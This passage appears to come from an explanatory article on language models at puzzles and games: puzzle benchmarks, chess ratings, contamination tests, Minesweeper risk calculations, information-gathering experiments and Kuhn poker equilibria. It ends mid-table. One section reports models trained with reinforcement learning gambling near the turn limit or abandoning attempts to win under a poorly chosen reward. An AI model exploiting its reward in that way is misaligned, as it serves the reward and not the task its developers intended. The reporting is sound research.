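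| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 5 (4×4) | 0 (9×4) | 5 (9×9) | 4 (9×9) |
| Tents | 5 (4×4) | 5 (6×6) | 5 (8×8) | 0 (15×15) |
| Towers | 5 (3×3) | 5 (4×4) | 5 (5×5) | 0 (6×6) |
| Net | 5 (2×2) | 0 (4×4) | 0 (5×5) | 0 (11×11) |

Some of the zeros probably come from faults in the test. No model solved an "easy" Sudoku, but the grid size is given as 9×4, which is presumably a mistake because Sudoku grids are square. Every model also failed to divide a grid of two squares into rectangles, though GPT-5 solved all five of the 5×5 versions. All of GPT-5's failures at the trivial level came from four of the 21 kinds of puzzle.

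The collapse at the hard level is more convincing because it affects nearly every puzzle. But in many cases the grid also became much larger, so it is unclear whether the puzzles required harder reasoning or just more of it. Towers grew only from 5×5 to 6×6, yet GPT-5 went from solving all five to solving none.

Output limits may have affected some of the other models. On five of the hard puzzles, Kimi K2's answers averaged exactly 65,536 tokens. That is 2¹⁶, a common limit, so the software probably cut off every attempt. GPT-5 averaged about 20,000 tokens at the hard level and showed no sign of hitting a limit.

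GPT-5's results also resemble the Apple finding that models write less when puzzles become too hard. In ten of the 21 puzzle types, it wrote less at the hard level than at the normal level. In Magnets, where the player places magnets according to clues, it solved all five normal puzzles with an average of 14,494 tokens, but failed all five hard ones with an average of 3,365. It apparently gave up or guessed long before it reached its token limit.

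These models are now more than a year behind the best. Blockchain News reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, ranked first among 51 models on Pencil Puzzle Bench, solving 56 per cent of the puzzles. This score cannot be compared with GPT-5's, which came from different puzzles.

### The structure of successful reasoning

Berdoz and colleagues also examined how the models' reasoning led to an answer. They looked at Tents and the three models whose reasoning they could read, which excluded GPT-5. Their software split each piece of reasoning into claims, such as "there is a tent in row 2, column 3", and linked each claim to the earlier ones it relied on.

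They then measured how closely the reasoning focused on the solution. The calculation starts with equal weight on every claim that relies on no other. The weight flows along the links to later claims, dividing equally where several links leave a claim. If |V| is the number of claims, |C*| is the number needed to state the solution, and H is the entropy of the weights (a measure of how widely they are spread), the efficiency is:

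η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|)

Suppose a text has 64 claims and the solution needs 4. If the weight is spread evenly over all 64, then H = log 64 and the efficiency is 0. The efficiency rises to 0.5 if the weight is spread evenly over 16 claims, and to 1 if it is spread evenly over 4.

At the same grid sizes, failed attempts were 57 per cent less efficient than successful ones. They contained more claims (256 on average, compared with 168), and the first error came about twice as early. Longer answers were no more efficient, and much of the extra text was checking.

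This suggests that failing models go wrong early instead of making one mistake near the end, but the comparison rests on only ten failed attempts. Another language model identified the links, and only 75.5 per cent of the 200 that the researchers checked by hand were completely correct.

### Chess puzzles and whole games

Chess is a stronger test of search because the player has to consider an opponent's replies. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. To generate the positions, the group started new games with six random moves by each side and then had Stockfish play on at a randomly chosen strength. The group kept positions where the weakened engine had missed the best move and removed those where the best move was an obvious capture.

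In December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40 per cent. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75 per cent. With so few puzzles each, those scores could easily be off by 10 or 20 points. Models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the puzzles in the human test than on the full set, so those puzzles were somewhat harder.

Some models did much worse. Signal to Noise (2026), a newsletter about AI, reported scores of about 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10 per cent for a Claude Opus model released months later. Unfinished answers may have contributed to the low scores but were probably not the main problem. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, examined the benchmark in October 2026 and found that several Claude setups often used up their token budgets without submitting a move. Epoch AI changed the software to ask for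 an immediate answer when this happens, retested every model it could, and found broadly similar scores.

Whole games test more than single positions, because a player has to deal with the results of its own earlier moves. *LLM Chess* (2025) had more than 50 models play full games by choosing actions in a conversation. Stronger opponents can make the test harder.

In Game Arena, a more recent test, 39 models had played 8,838 games of chess against each other by November 2026. Plomecka and colleagues report the results as Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A player rated 400 points higher should score about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. They set the weakest model's rating at 0, so the ratings cannot be compared with human ones.

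| Model | Chess rating | Average tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | 16,255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,459 | 11,455 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 | 6,684 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,372 | 2,993 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,315 | 2,231 |
| o3 | 931 | 19,572 |
| Grok 4.7 | 844 | 29,989 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 7,244 |

Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 87 per cent against Claude Fable 5.2, which should beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in almost every game. Anthropic's models therefore became much better at chess in the 14 months between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026).

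Writing more did not reliably lead to better play. Grok 4.7 used 13 times as many tokens as Claude Fable 5.2 and was rated 471 points lower. Claude Fable 5.2 can't have written out a full search even two moves deep on an average turn, because listing 900 replies at three tokens each would take 2,700 tokens, which is more than it used. It must have considered only a few promising moves, done much of the work internally, or both.

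### Search or recall?

A model might also do well because of contamination, meaning that the test material or its solutions appeared in the model's training data. A famous chess problem is a poor test because many websites give the solution. Small puzzles have the same weakness. A 4×4 Sudoku has only 288 possible completed grids, and a model could have seen all of them. A 9×9 Sudoku has about 6.7 × 10²¹, so a newly generated puzzle is almost certainly new to the model.

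A model can't have memorized the answer to a new puzzle, but it may still know a great deal about the game. The results of Berdoz and colleagues are consistent with this. The four models together solved only seven hard puzzles, and five were Sudokus. Sudoku is probably the most widely discussed of the 21 puzzles, so the models may have learned its standard techniques from guides and worked solutions. But it was also the only puzzle whose grid did not grow between the normal and hard levels, which may be the simpler explanation.

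Chess has been written about even more. In 2024, Willison observed that only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess. He thought the reason was their training data, and cited an OpenAI paper according to which GPT-4's data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. In 2026, Google's Gemini models hold eight of the top twelve places in Game Arena's chess ranking.

If chess ratings mainly reflected a general ability to search, models that are good at chess should also be good at other board games. Game Arena's rankings show that this is only partly true. The table gives each model's place among the 39:

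| Model | Chess | Checkers | Dots and Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6 | 23 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 12 | 24 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 6 | 6 |

Claude Opus 5 is much better at checkers than Gemini 3.5 Flash and much worse at chess. Both games are fully visible, free of chance and too large to search completely, so the models' opposite results most likely come from how much each has learned about each game. To explain the low Claude scores on Epoch AI's puzzles, *Signal to Noise* similarly argues that a model's chess should match its general reasoning unless the developer trained it specifically for chess. However, Gemini 4 Carbon leads in all three games, which chess knowledge alone cannot explain.

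Disguising a game gives more direct evidence. Świechowski and colleagues changed the names in the rules while keeping the logic the same, so that a word like "rook" no longer gave away how the piece moves. They tried random strings of characters, numbered placeholders such as "term1", and unrelated ordinary words such as "chair". The table shows how often each model gave the exact state after five moves:

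| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro still succeeded more than half the time, so it was largely working from the rules it had been given. Świechowski and colleagues describe the overall decline as mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller open model from OpenAI that lost most of its ability.

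The models may have declined because meaningful names make it easier to keep track of many facts, for people as well as models, so the decline does not prove that they had been remembering the games. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with ordinary words, probably because their usual meanings interfered with the rules. The effect also varied by game. With numbered placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 100 to 60 per cent in the maze game and from 65 to 55 per cent in chess, but rose from 65 to 90 per cent in checkers.

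A mistake in one of the games gives clearer evidence that prior knowledge can override the rules. The written instructions for farmers, a trading game, left out two rules that common sense would require, such as that a player who buys a new product loses the old one. The two Gemini models applied the missing rules anyway, so their answers were wrong. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omissions. It could evidently tell the written rules from the sensible ones, but it did not follow the written rules while playing.

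Keeping the test secret is another way to limit contamination. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI will not name the game, and it publishes no prompts, example positions or model answers. Developers therefore cannot easily train a model for this test, as they could for chess. A model can still benefit from knowing the original game, so a high score would not prove that it was searching from scratch. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Generality Labs could find faults in *Chess Puzzles* because it had access to the test, but readers of the *Mystery Game* scores have to trust that every position has one best move.

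## What does Minesweeper require beyond deduction?

Unlike Sudoku, Minesweeper can force even a perfect reasoner to risk hitting a mine, because the numbers on the board often fit several mine layouts. For this reason, some benchmarks class the game as stochastic, although its mines never move. The player has to prove cells safe where the clues allow it, estimate the risk of the other cells when none can be proven safe, and choose clicks that will reveal a lot.

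Proof in Minesweeper works much as it does in Sudoku. Suppose one clue means that exactly one of the cells A and B holds a mine, and another means that exactly one of A, B and C does. The mine in A or B is the only one the second clue allows, so C is safe whichever of those two cells holds the mine.

### Counting the layouts

Now suppose the second clue covers B, C and D instead. There is one mine in {A, B} and one in {B, C, D}. Three mines remain on the board, and ten other unopened cells touch no clue. No cell is provably safe any more, and three layouts of A to D fit the clues:

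| Mines among A to D | Mines left for the ten other cells | Ways to place them | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 45 | 69% |
| A and C | 1 | 10 | 15% |
| A and D | 1 | 10 | 15% |

Any mine outside A to D must be in one of the ten other cells. If B holds the only mine near the clues, two mines are left, and there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 ways to place them. If A and C both hold mines, one is left, and it has 10 possible places. Because the program places mines uniformly at random, every complete arrangement is equally likely. The layout with a mine at B accounts for 45 of the 65 arrangements.

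Adding up the layouts gives the risk of each cell. B has a 69 per cent chance of holding a mine, A has a 31 per cent chance (20/65), and C and D have a 15 per cent chance each. The other ten cells hold an average of (45 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 65 = 1.69 mines between them, so each has a 17 per cent chance.

The three layouts are not equally likely, and B is more than four times as dangerous as C. Counting the layouts equally would give A a risk of 67 per cent and B, C and D a risk of 33 per cent each, so a player who did this would think B was as safe as C.

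The correct calculation is a belief-state update, also called Bayesian updating. Its formula, Bayes' rule, is:

P(layout | clues) = P(clues | layout) × P(layout) / P(clues)

Without the clues, three mines could lie in the 14 unopened cells in 364 ways, each with probability 1/364. An arrangement either produces exactly these clues or doesn't, so P(clues | arrangement) is 1 or 0. The clues rule out 299 arrangements and leave the other 65 with probability 1/65 each.

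The risks also depend on the total number of mines. If eight mines remained instead of three, the weights would be 120 for B and 210 for each of the other two layouts, and B's risk would fall to 22 per cent. A would then be the most dangerous of the four cells, even with the same two clues.

Simple shortcuts for estimating risk can go wrong here. *AutoHarness* (2026), which has language models write code to play games, includes a Minesweeper program that first looks for provably safe cells and guesses if it finds none. To estimate a cell's risk, the program takes each neighbouring clue, divides the number of mines still to be found around it by the number of unopened cells around it, and averages the results. In the example above, A's estimated risk is 1/2 and B's is (1/2 + 1/3) / 2, or about 42 per cent. The program ranks B as safer than A because averaging does not account for a single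 mine at B satisfying both clues.

### Equal risks, different information

C and D are the safest cells in the example, and their risks are equal. As on the five-square strip, the better one to open is the one whose number reveals more, and that depends on where they are. Suppose A to D form the top row of the board, with D at the right-hand edge, and the player has already identified two mines in the row below:

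| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | mine | 3 | mine |

The ten other cells are too far away to touch any of these. If the player opens C and survives, C always shows a 3, because it touches the two known mines and the one that must be at B or D. The player therefore learns only that C is safe. If the player opens D and survives, D shows a 1 when C is safe and a 2 when C holds a mine, so in either case the player can work out the rest of the row.

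Opening D first therefore gets the player through the row with probability 55/65, or 85 per cent. A player who opens C first must next open A or D, and survives both clicks only if the mine is at B, which has a probability of 69 per cent. (Clearing the ten other cells first might help, since the number of mines found there would reveal the layout too.)

The value of information is how much it improves the expected result of the player's later decisions. C's number is worth nothing here, but D's is worth 15 percentage points because without it the player would have to guess again.

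The value of a click is different from the amount of information it gives, which can be measured by the expected reduction in the entropy of the player's beliefs. Opening D yields 1.20 bits, A 0.89 and C 0.62. But A is no better than C as a first click, since the player gets through the row 69 per cent of the time with either. Some of the information from A comes from hitting a mine, when it is too late to use.

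### Tests of deduction alone

Early tests of language models concentrated on deduction. In *Assessing Logical Puzzle Solving in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and Zhang (2024) asked models to locate mines from the clues in Minesweeper, using a format that would not have been in their training data. The researchers found that models, including GPT-4, had the basic abilities the task required but struggled to combine them in multi-step reasoning.

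Two years later, models hardly ever fail at short deductions. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, showed models pictures of 4×4 or 5×5 boards with 7 to 14 unopened cells. On some boards the model had to name a cell that was certain to be safe, and on others a cell that was certain to hold a mine. The clues prove every accepted answer, so these boards don't require guessing or weighing possible layouts.

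The study used 100 main puzzles, of which 20 were Minesweeper and the rest were Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic and a puzzle about placing rooks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave valid answers between 98.0 and 99.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. These figures pool all five types, but even if every error had been in Minesweeper, GPT-5.6 Sol would have answered at least 90 per cent of those puzzles correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 98 per cent.

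The comparison with GPT-4 is loose because the boards and questions differed. Each of the newer puzzles had between three and eight correct answers, so a model could pick the easiest. This may often take only one step, such as noticing that a clue already has all its mines. The results show that models can reliably make short deductions from a picture, but a full board may require much longer ones.

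When several cells were provably safe, the models also tended to choose the same one each time. Wang and colleagues measured the variety of answers on a scale from 0 (always the same cell) to 1 (all correct cells equally often). On Minesweeper, people scored 0.93, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.54, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.33 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.21. Drawing a gold outline around some cells shifted the models' choices more than people's. All correct cells earned the same credit, so the study could not show whether the models preferred cells that would reveal more in a real game.

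### Full games

A player may lose a full game because of a missed deduction, a poor estimate or bad luck. Only a test whose boards never force a guess can rule out the last two causes, and among the tests described here, only the puzzles of Wang and colleagues clearly meet that condition. Scores on full games should therefore count as evidence about a mixture of skills.

*S³Gym* used 9×9 boards with 10 to 20 mines, and its scored games ended at the first mine. Between these games, a model played practice games with two extra lives. It carried its experience forward either as a full record or as a summary that it wrote itself. The average scores, on a scale where the best result was 1, were:

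| Model | With full record | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.604 | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.482 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.421 | 0.466 |
| o3-mini | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.063 | 0.438 |
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.042 | 0.012 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two models in the table without extended reasoning, score close to zero. But each average comes from only about 33 games, so small differences mean little. It is also unclear how far GPT-5.5 is from the best possible result. Mines fill between 12 and 25 per cent of the cells on these boards, so even a perfect player would lose that share of games on the first click unless the program protects it.

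Training can greatly raise small models' scores. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, without its extended reasoning mode. The model won 4.5 per cent of games at the first attempt. After training with one standard method of reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to wins, it won 48.8 per cent.

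Second and third attempts at the same board raised that model's success rate only to 51.6 per cent. If the attempts had been independent and every board equally hard, three tries would have given about 87 per cent. Some boards are harder than others, but the small gain suggests that the model often repeated the play that had just failed. Jiang and colleagues then trained the model across several attempts, so that it could be rewarded in later games for what it learned in earlier ones. Its Minesweeper results were 14 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

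The improvement involves exploration that a single game of Minesweeper doesn't allow. Each new attempt starts from the same position, so a player who hits a mine, which would lose an ordinary game, can avoid it next time.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward instead. Its version of Minesweeper limits the number of turns. Opening every safe cell earns 1 point, hitting a mine earns 0, and reaching the end without doing either earns partial credit, c. If a player's last available guess wins with probability p, guessing beats stopping on average only when p is greater than c. Any guess that could win is therefore worth making when there is no partial credit, but when c = 0.5 the player should guess only if the odds are better than even.

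The researchers trained a newer version of Qwen3-4B for 250 steps and tested it on 500 new boards with a limit of 12 turns. They used two related training methods, which differ only in whether stopping safely counts:

| Credit for stopping safely | Solved | Hit a mine | Stopped safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
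| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |

With a credit of 0.5, the model hit fewer mines and also solved more boards, although one would expect a more cautious player to solve fewer. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe led it to positions from which it could still win. The 10-point gain is too large to be explained by the choice of test boards, though repeating the training might produce a different gain. A credit of 0.25 did not improve the solve rate.

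The model trained without credit for stopping hit many more mines in the second half of the game. Arora and colleagues attribute this to gambling, because when the model is running out of turns, a wild guess might still win and a safe move earns nothing. Late positions may also be harder because the easy deductions come first, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. The model trained with a credit of 0.5 had the same kinds of boards and hit far fewer mines near the end.

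Partial credit is easy to get wrong. When the researchers used a standard method that maximizes the average reward, a credit of 0.5 made the model stop trying to win altogether. It solved no boards and hit no mines. Their own method maximizes this quantity instead, where S is the probability of solving the board and E the probability of hitting a mine:

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E)

As S approaches 0, log S falls without limit, so a model that never wins is under strong pressure to change.

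### The four-button experiment

Minesweeper scores do not separate poor choices of click from misread results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a simpler game that does. The player has four buttons, and each press produces a red or green light. One button gives red 90 per cent of the time, and the other three give red half the time. The player makes between 2 and 15 presses and then names the biased button. Only that answer earns or loses points. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable, which tests whether the player can find a sensible alternative when the preferred button is missing.

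Here the evidence changes probabilities without ruling out any button. Each of the four buttons starts with a 25 per cent chance of being the biased one. A red light is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from an ordinary one, so it multiplies the pressed button's weight by 1.8. A green light multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which cancels almost three reds. After one red from button A, the weights are 1.8, 1, 1 and 1, and A's probability is 1.8 / 4.8, or 37.5 per cent.

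The researchers calculated the best possible strategy by working backwards from the last press through all 490,314 possible combinations of red and green counts. The strategy is simply to press the available button most likely to be biased each time, and to name the most likely one at the end. It succeeds 41.7 per cent of the time after two presses and 83.4 per cent after fifteen, and averages 67.8 per cent over all game lengths. The rule depends on the numbers in this game. With a weaker bias, for example, pressing a different button can be slightly better.

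Because the best strategy is known, Guiomar and colleagues could divide each player's shortfall into two parts. They calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have named the right button after seeing the same lights as the player. The gap between that figure and the best strategy's 67.8 per cent is the loss from gathering evidence badly, and the rest of the shortfall is the loss from weighing the evidence badly.

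Forty-six people each played 100 games in a live competition. They succeeded about 61 per cent of the time, though individuals ranged from roughly 37 to 77 per cent. Their choice of buttons was close to the best possible and lost them 1.5 percentage points. They lost another 5.8 points by drawing weaker conclusions than the lights supported.

The researchers tested eight reasoning models at low and high effort, meaning with little or much working before each answer. Results for four of them, in percentage points lost, were:

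| Model | Gathering, low effort | Gathering, high effort | Weighing, low effort | Weighing, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Across all eight, extended reasoning cut the weighing loss by an average of 10.9 points, to 2.9, and the gathering loss by 3.0 points, to 5.1. The weighing loss was larger to begin with, but it also fell by a larger proportion, about four fifths compared with little more than a third for the gathering loss. At high effort, most of the models weighed evidence better than people did, but none gathered it as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close enough that chance could explain the gap.

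The models' neglect of the presses was not due to too little reasoning. At high effort, GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on a press and 2,000 to 5,000 on a final answer. Illegal moves were not the main cause either. People played on a screen that prevented them from pressing an unavailable button, whereas models could waste a turn on one. When the researchers left out games with such mistakes, the weighing loss still fell by 10.4 points and the gathering loss by 3.9.

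More likely, models don't apply their beliefs consistently. At the end of a game, they usually name the button the evidence favours, yet during the game they press it less often than people do. They may be spreading their presses to test every button fairly, which would make sense in many experiments but is wasteful in this one.

The gathering loss is a rough measure, however. Even badly chosen presses produce some evidence, so a player can't lose many points this way. Qwen 7B, a small and generally weak model, had a gathering loss of 5.4 points, lower than GPT-5's at high effort. With 1,400 games, Qwen's figure could easily be off by almost 3 points, so averages over several models are more informative than a comparison of any two. The eight models tested at both levels of effort date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

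One published game shows how extended reasoning helps. Button C had given five reds and two greens, A three reds and one green, and B and D one of each. By Bayes' rule, the probability is 44 per cent for A and 29 per cent for C. At low effort, GPT-OSS 20B noted only that C had given two reds, and answered C. At high effort, it listed all fifteen presses, worked out that A had the highest share of reds, and correctly answered A.

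The share of reds is the wrong rule. A button with one press and one red has a perfect share but a weight of only 1.8, while a button with nine reds and one green has a share of 90 per cent and a weight of about 40. The model reached the right answer because share and weight favoured the same button in this game. Correct final choices do not prove that a model is calculating probabilities correctly, though a rough rule may be enough in most games of this length.

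Much of the benefit of the extra working may come from careful counting. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of observations and asked about the probabilities, so the models did not have to gather any information. When the prompt stated how often each outcome had occurred, GPT-4.1 mini identified the most common one at least 96 per cent of the time, even with 54 possible outcomes. When models had to count from a list of raw observations, their performance fell sharply as the list grew. Estimating risk in Minesweeper is harder still, because the player has to count possible layouts that are not listed.

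### Mastermind and Twenty Questions

Mastermind allows a similar separation. A good guess leaves few possible codes, whatever the answer. For example, a two-letter code made from A, B, C and D, with repeats allowed, has 16 possibilities. The least helpful answer leaves nine codes after the guess AA, but only six after AB. Knuth's 1977 algorithm always chooses the guess whose least helpful answer leaves the fewest codes.

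Golde, Haller and colleagues (2025), in *MastermindEval*, tested models in two ways. In one test, the model played the game and chose its own guesses. In the other, Knuth's algorithm had already made enough guesses to leave a single possible code, and the model had one chance to name it. The second test, like the puzzles of Wang and colleagues, requires only deduction. Each model played 100 games, with these results for codes of four symbols chosen from six:

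| Model | Names the only remaining code | Wins with its own guesses |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 33% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 30% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. A model playing the game can make several attempts at the code, which is probably why GPT-4o won far more often than it solved the deduction task. Even so, o3-mini combined the clues almost perfectly when someone else had chosen the guesses, and did worse when it had to choose them itself.

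This agrees with the button experiment. Models without extended reasoning fail mainly at working out what the evidence means. Extended reasoning largely fixes that, and choosing what to find out becomes the larger weakness. The Mastermind evidence is weaker, though, because a game also involves a longer conversation, and a model can lose track of earlier answers. o3-mini also won 92 per cent of games with a longer code of five symbols from seven, so difficulty does not affect its results in a simple way.

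In Twenty Questions, the player identifies an item from a known list by asking yes-or-no questions. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) prove in *Game of Thought* that if any question is allowed and every item is equally likely, the best strategy is to split the remaining items in half each time, so eight items take exactly three questions. In the button game, the best move is instead to test the most likely option, and in Minesweeper the most revealing click may be too likely to hit a mine. A model that has learned one rule for gathering information could therefore do well in one of these games and badly in another.

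Cui and colleagues also built a system in which a language model proposes questions and a separate program decides which to ask. In the worst case, this system did better than asking a model directly. This fits the other findings, since the model's own choice of question could be improved, but the comparison does not measure how well the model weighed the answers.

They mainly study what happens when an opponent picks the item to make the game as long as possible. Suppose there are three items and three questions, and the answer to each question is "no" for a different item and "yes" for the other two. If a player always starts with the same question, the opponent can avoid the item it would identify immediately, so the player always needs two questions. A player who picks the first question at random has a 1/3 chance of finishing after one question and needs 5/3 questions on average, whichever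 item the opponent chooses.

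## What does poker add when the hidden information belongs to an opponent?

In Minesweeper, the rules fix how each number depends on the mines. In poker, a player learns about the hidden cards mainly from the opponent's bets, but the rules don't tie a bet to a particular card. The more often an opponent bluffs, the weaker a bet is as evidence of a good hand. So to apply Bayes' rule, a player needs to know something about the opponent's strategy as well as the deck.

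The opponent draws conclusions in the same way. If a player bets every good hand and no bad ones, each bet reveals a good hand, and the opponent can fold whenever their own hand is worse. To prevent this, the player has to bet some bad hands too. In a small enough game, one can calculate exactly how often.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls, adding a chip and comparing cards, or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins the two chips. If the second player bets instead, the first player must call or fold.

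Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player may have the jack or the king, and the second player cannot tell these two states apart, so together they form one information set. The whole game has twelve information sets, six for each player, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In poker, a player's "range" is the set of hands they could hold, each with its probability. The first player's range is half jack and half king before the bet, and afterward it depends on how often the first player bets each card.

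The queen beats only the jack, so a call wins only if the bet is a bluff. The pot contains three chips (one from each player at the start, plus the bet), and a call costs one. If a fraction q of the first player's bets are bluffs, calling gains this much on average compared with folding:

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

The result is zero when q is 1/4. The second player should fold every queen if a smaller share of the bets are bluffs, and call with every queen if a larger share are. This threshold rises with the size of the bet. With a two-chip bet, the second player would risk two chips to win four, so the threshold would be one bluff in every three bets.

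Now suppose the second player folds every queen. The first player should then bluff with every jack. If the first player also bets every king, half the bets are bluffs, so the second player should start calling with every queen. Bluffing then loses money, so the first player stops, and the second player should go back to folding. This cycle ends only if each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

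The first player can make the queen indifferent by betting the jack a third as often as the king, because a quarter of the bets are then bluffs. The second player has to make the jack indifferent in turn. Compared with checking, a bluff loses one extra chip if the second player has the king. If the second player has the queen, the bluff gains two chips when the queen folds and loses one when it calls. The two cards are equally likely, so if the queen calls with probability c, the bluff gains on average:

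−1/2 + 1/2 × [2(1 − c) − c] = (1 − 3c)/2

This is zero when the queen calls a third of the time. A strategy of this sort, which picks actions at random with set probabilities, is a mixed strategy. A set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own is a Nash equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) gives the full solution, where α is any number from 0 to 1/3:

| Probability that... | Jack | Queen | King |
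|---|---|---|---|
| the first player bets | α | 0 | 3α |
| the first player checks, then calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| the second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| the second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The second row gives the probability of calling after the player has checked and the opponent has bet. In each of these equilibria, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

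### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

At equilibrium, all the actions that a player mixes between have the same expected value. If one were better, the player would choose it every time. Players can therefore mix these actions in the wrong proportions against an equilibrium opponent without lowering their expected winnings, so a test that measures only winnings against such an opponent will miss the error.

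In the equilibrium where α is 1/3, the first player bets every king and a third of the jacks. The next table shows what happens if the first player changes one part of this strategy. The figures are average chips per hand, first against an opponent who keeps to the equilibrium and then against one who knows the first player's strategy and plays the best response to it.

| First player's strategy | Equilibrium opponent | Best-responding opponent |
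|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Never bluffs with the jack | −1/18 | −1/9 |
| Bets every queen | −1/9 | −1/9 |

A first player who never bluffs scores as well as a perfect player against the equilibrium opponent, who still calls with a queen a third of the time even though the first player now bets only with a king. An opponent who notices can fold every queen, which doubles the first player's loss. By contrast, betting the queen loses money even if the opponent never adjusts, because the jack folds and the king calls.

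*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expected-value mistakes from frequency mistakes. An expected-value mistake is an action that equilibrium play avoids because it costs money. A frequency mistake is using an acceptable action too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, only frequency mistakes are possible, because any choice breaks even against an opponent who plays at random. The mistake of always choosing rock therefore doesn't show in a player's results until an opponent starts choosing paper more often.

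Exploitability, which covers both kinds, is the amount a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy beyond the value of the game. The player who never bluffs has an exploitability of 1/9 − 1/18, or 1/18 of a chip. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* calculates exploitability for a set of strategies, one for each player, by averaging how much each player could gain by switching to an exact best response. This average is zero only for a Nash equilibrium.

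Programs called solvers find strategies with low exploitability. The usual method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), plays both sides of the game repeatedly. After each round, it calculates how much better each action would have done at each information set, a quantity called regret, and then favours the actions with the highest regret. Its average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, according to the economics survey, an improved version, CFR+, brings exploitability below 0.01 within 340 rounds.

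At least one small language model plays Kuhn poker much like a player who never bluffs. *Skill Issue* (2026) had models play the game in several languages. In every language, Google's Gemma bet its kings at least 92 per cent of the time and bluffed at most 2.4 per cent of the time. It also bet the queen, the middle card, 42 per cent of the time in Malay and 63 per cent in Hebrew. Betting the queen when acting first is a mistake that loses a sixth of a chip on average against an equilibrium opponent. Gemma evidently distinguished strong cards from weak ones, but it had trouble playing the queen and bluffing with the jack, which cannot win a showdown.

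### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Provost and colleagues work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training. ("GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", poker players' term for near-equilibrium play.) They had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against the company's program. Each player has two private cards and shares up to five more, which are dealt in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. The models received a text description of each hand and had no calculators or other tools.

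Scores are in big blinds per hundred hands, or bb/100. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A statistical correction removes much of the luck of the cards from the results, and the margins in this table are one standard error:

| Player | bb/100 |
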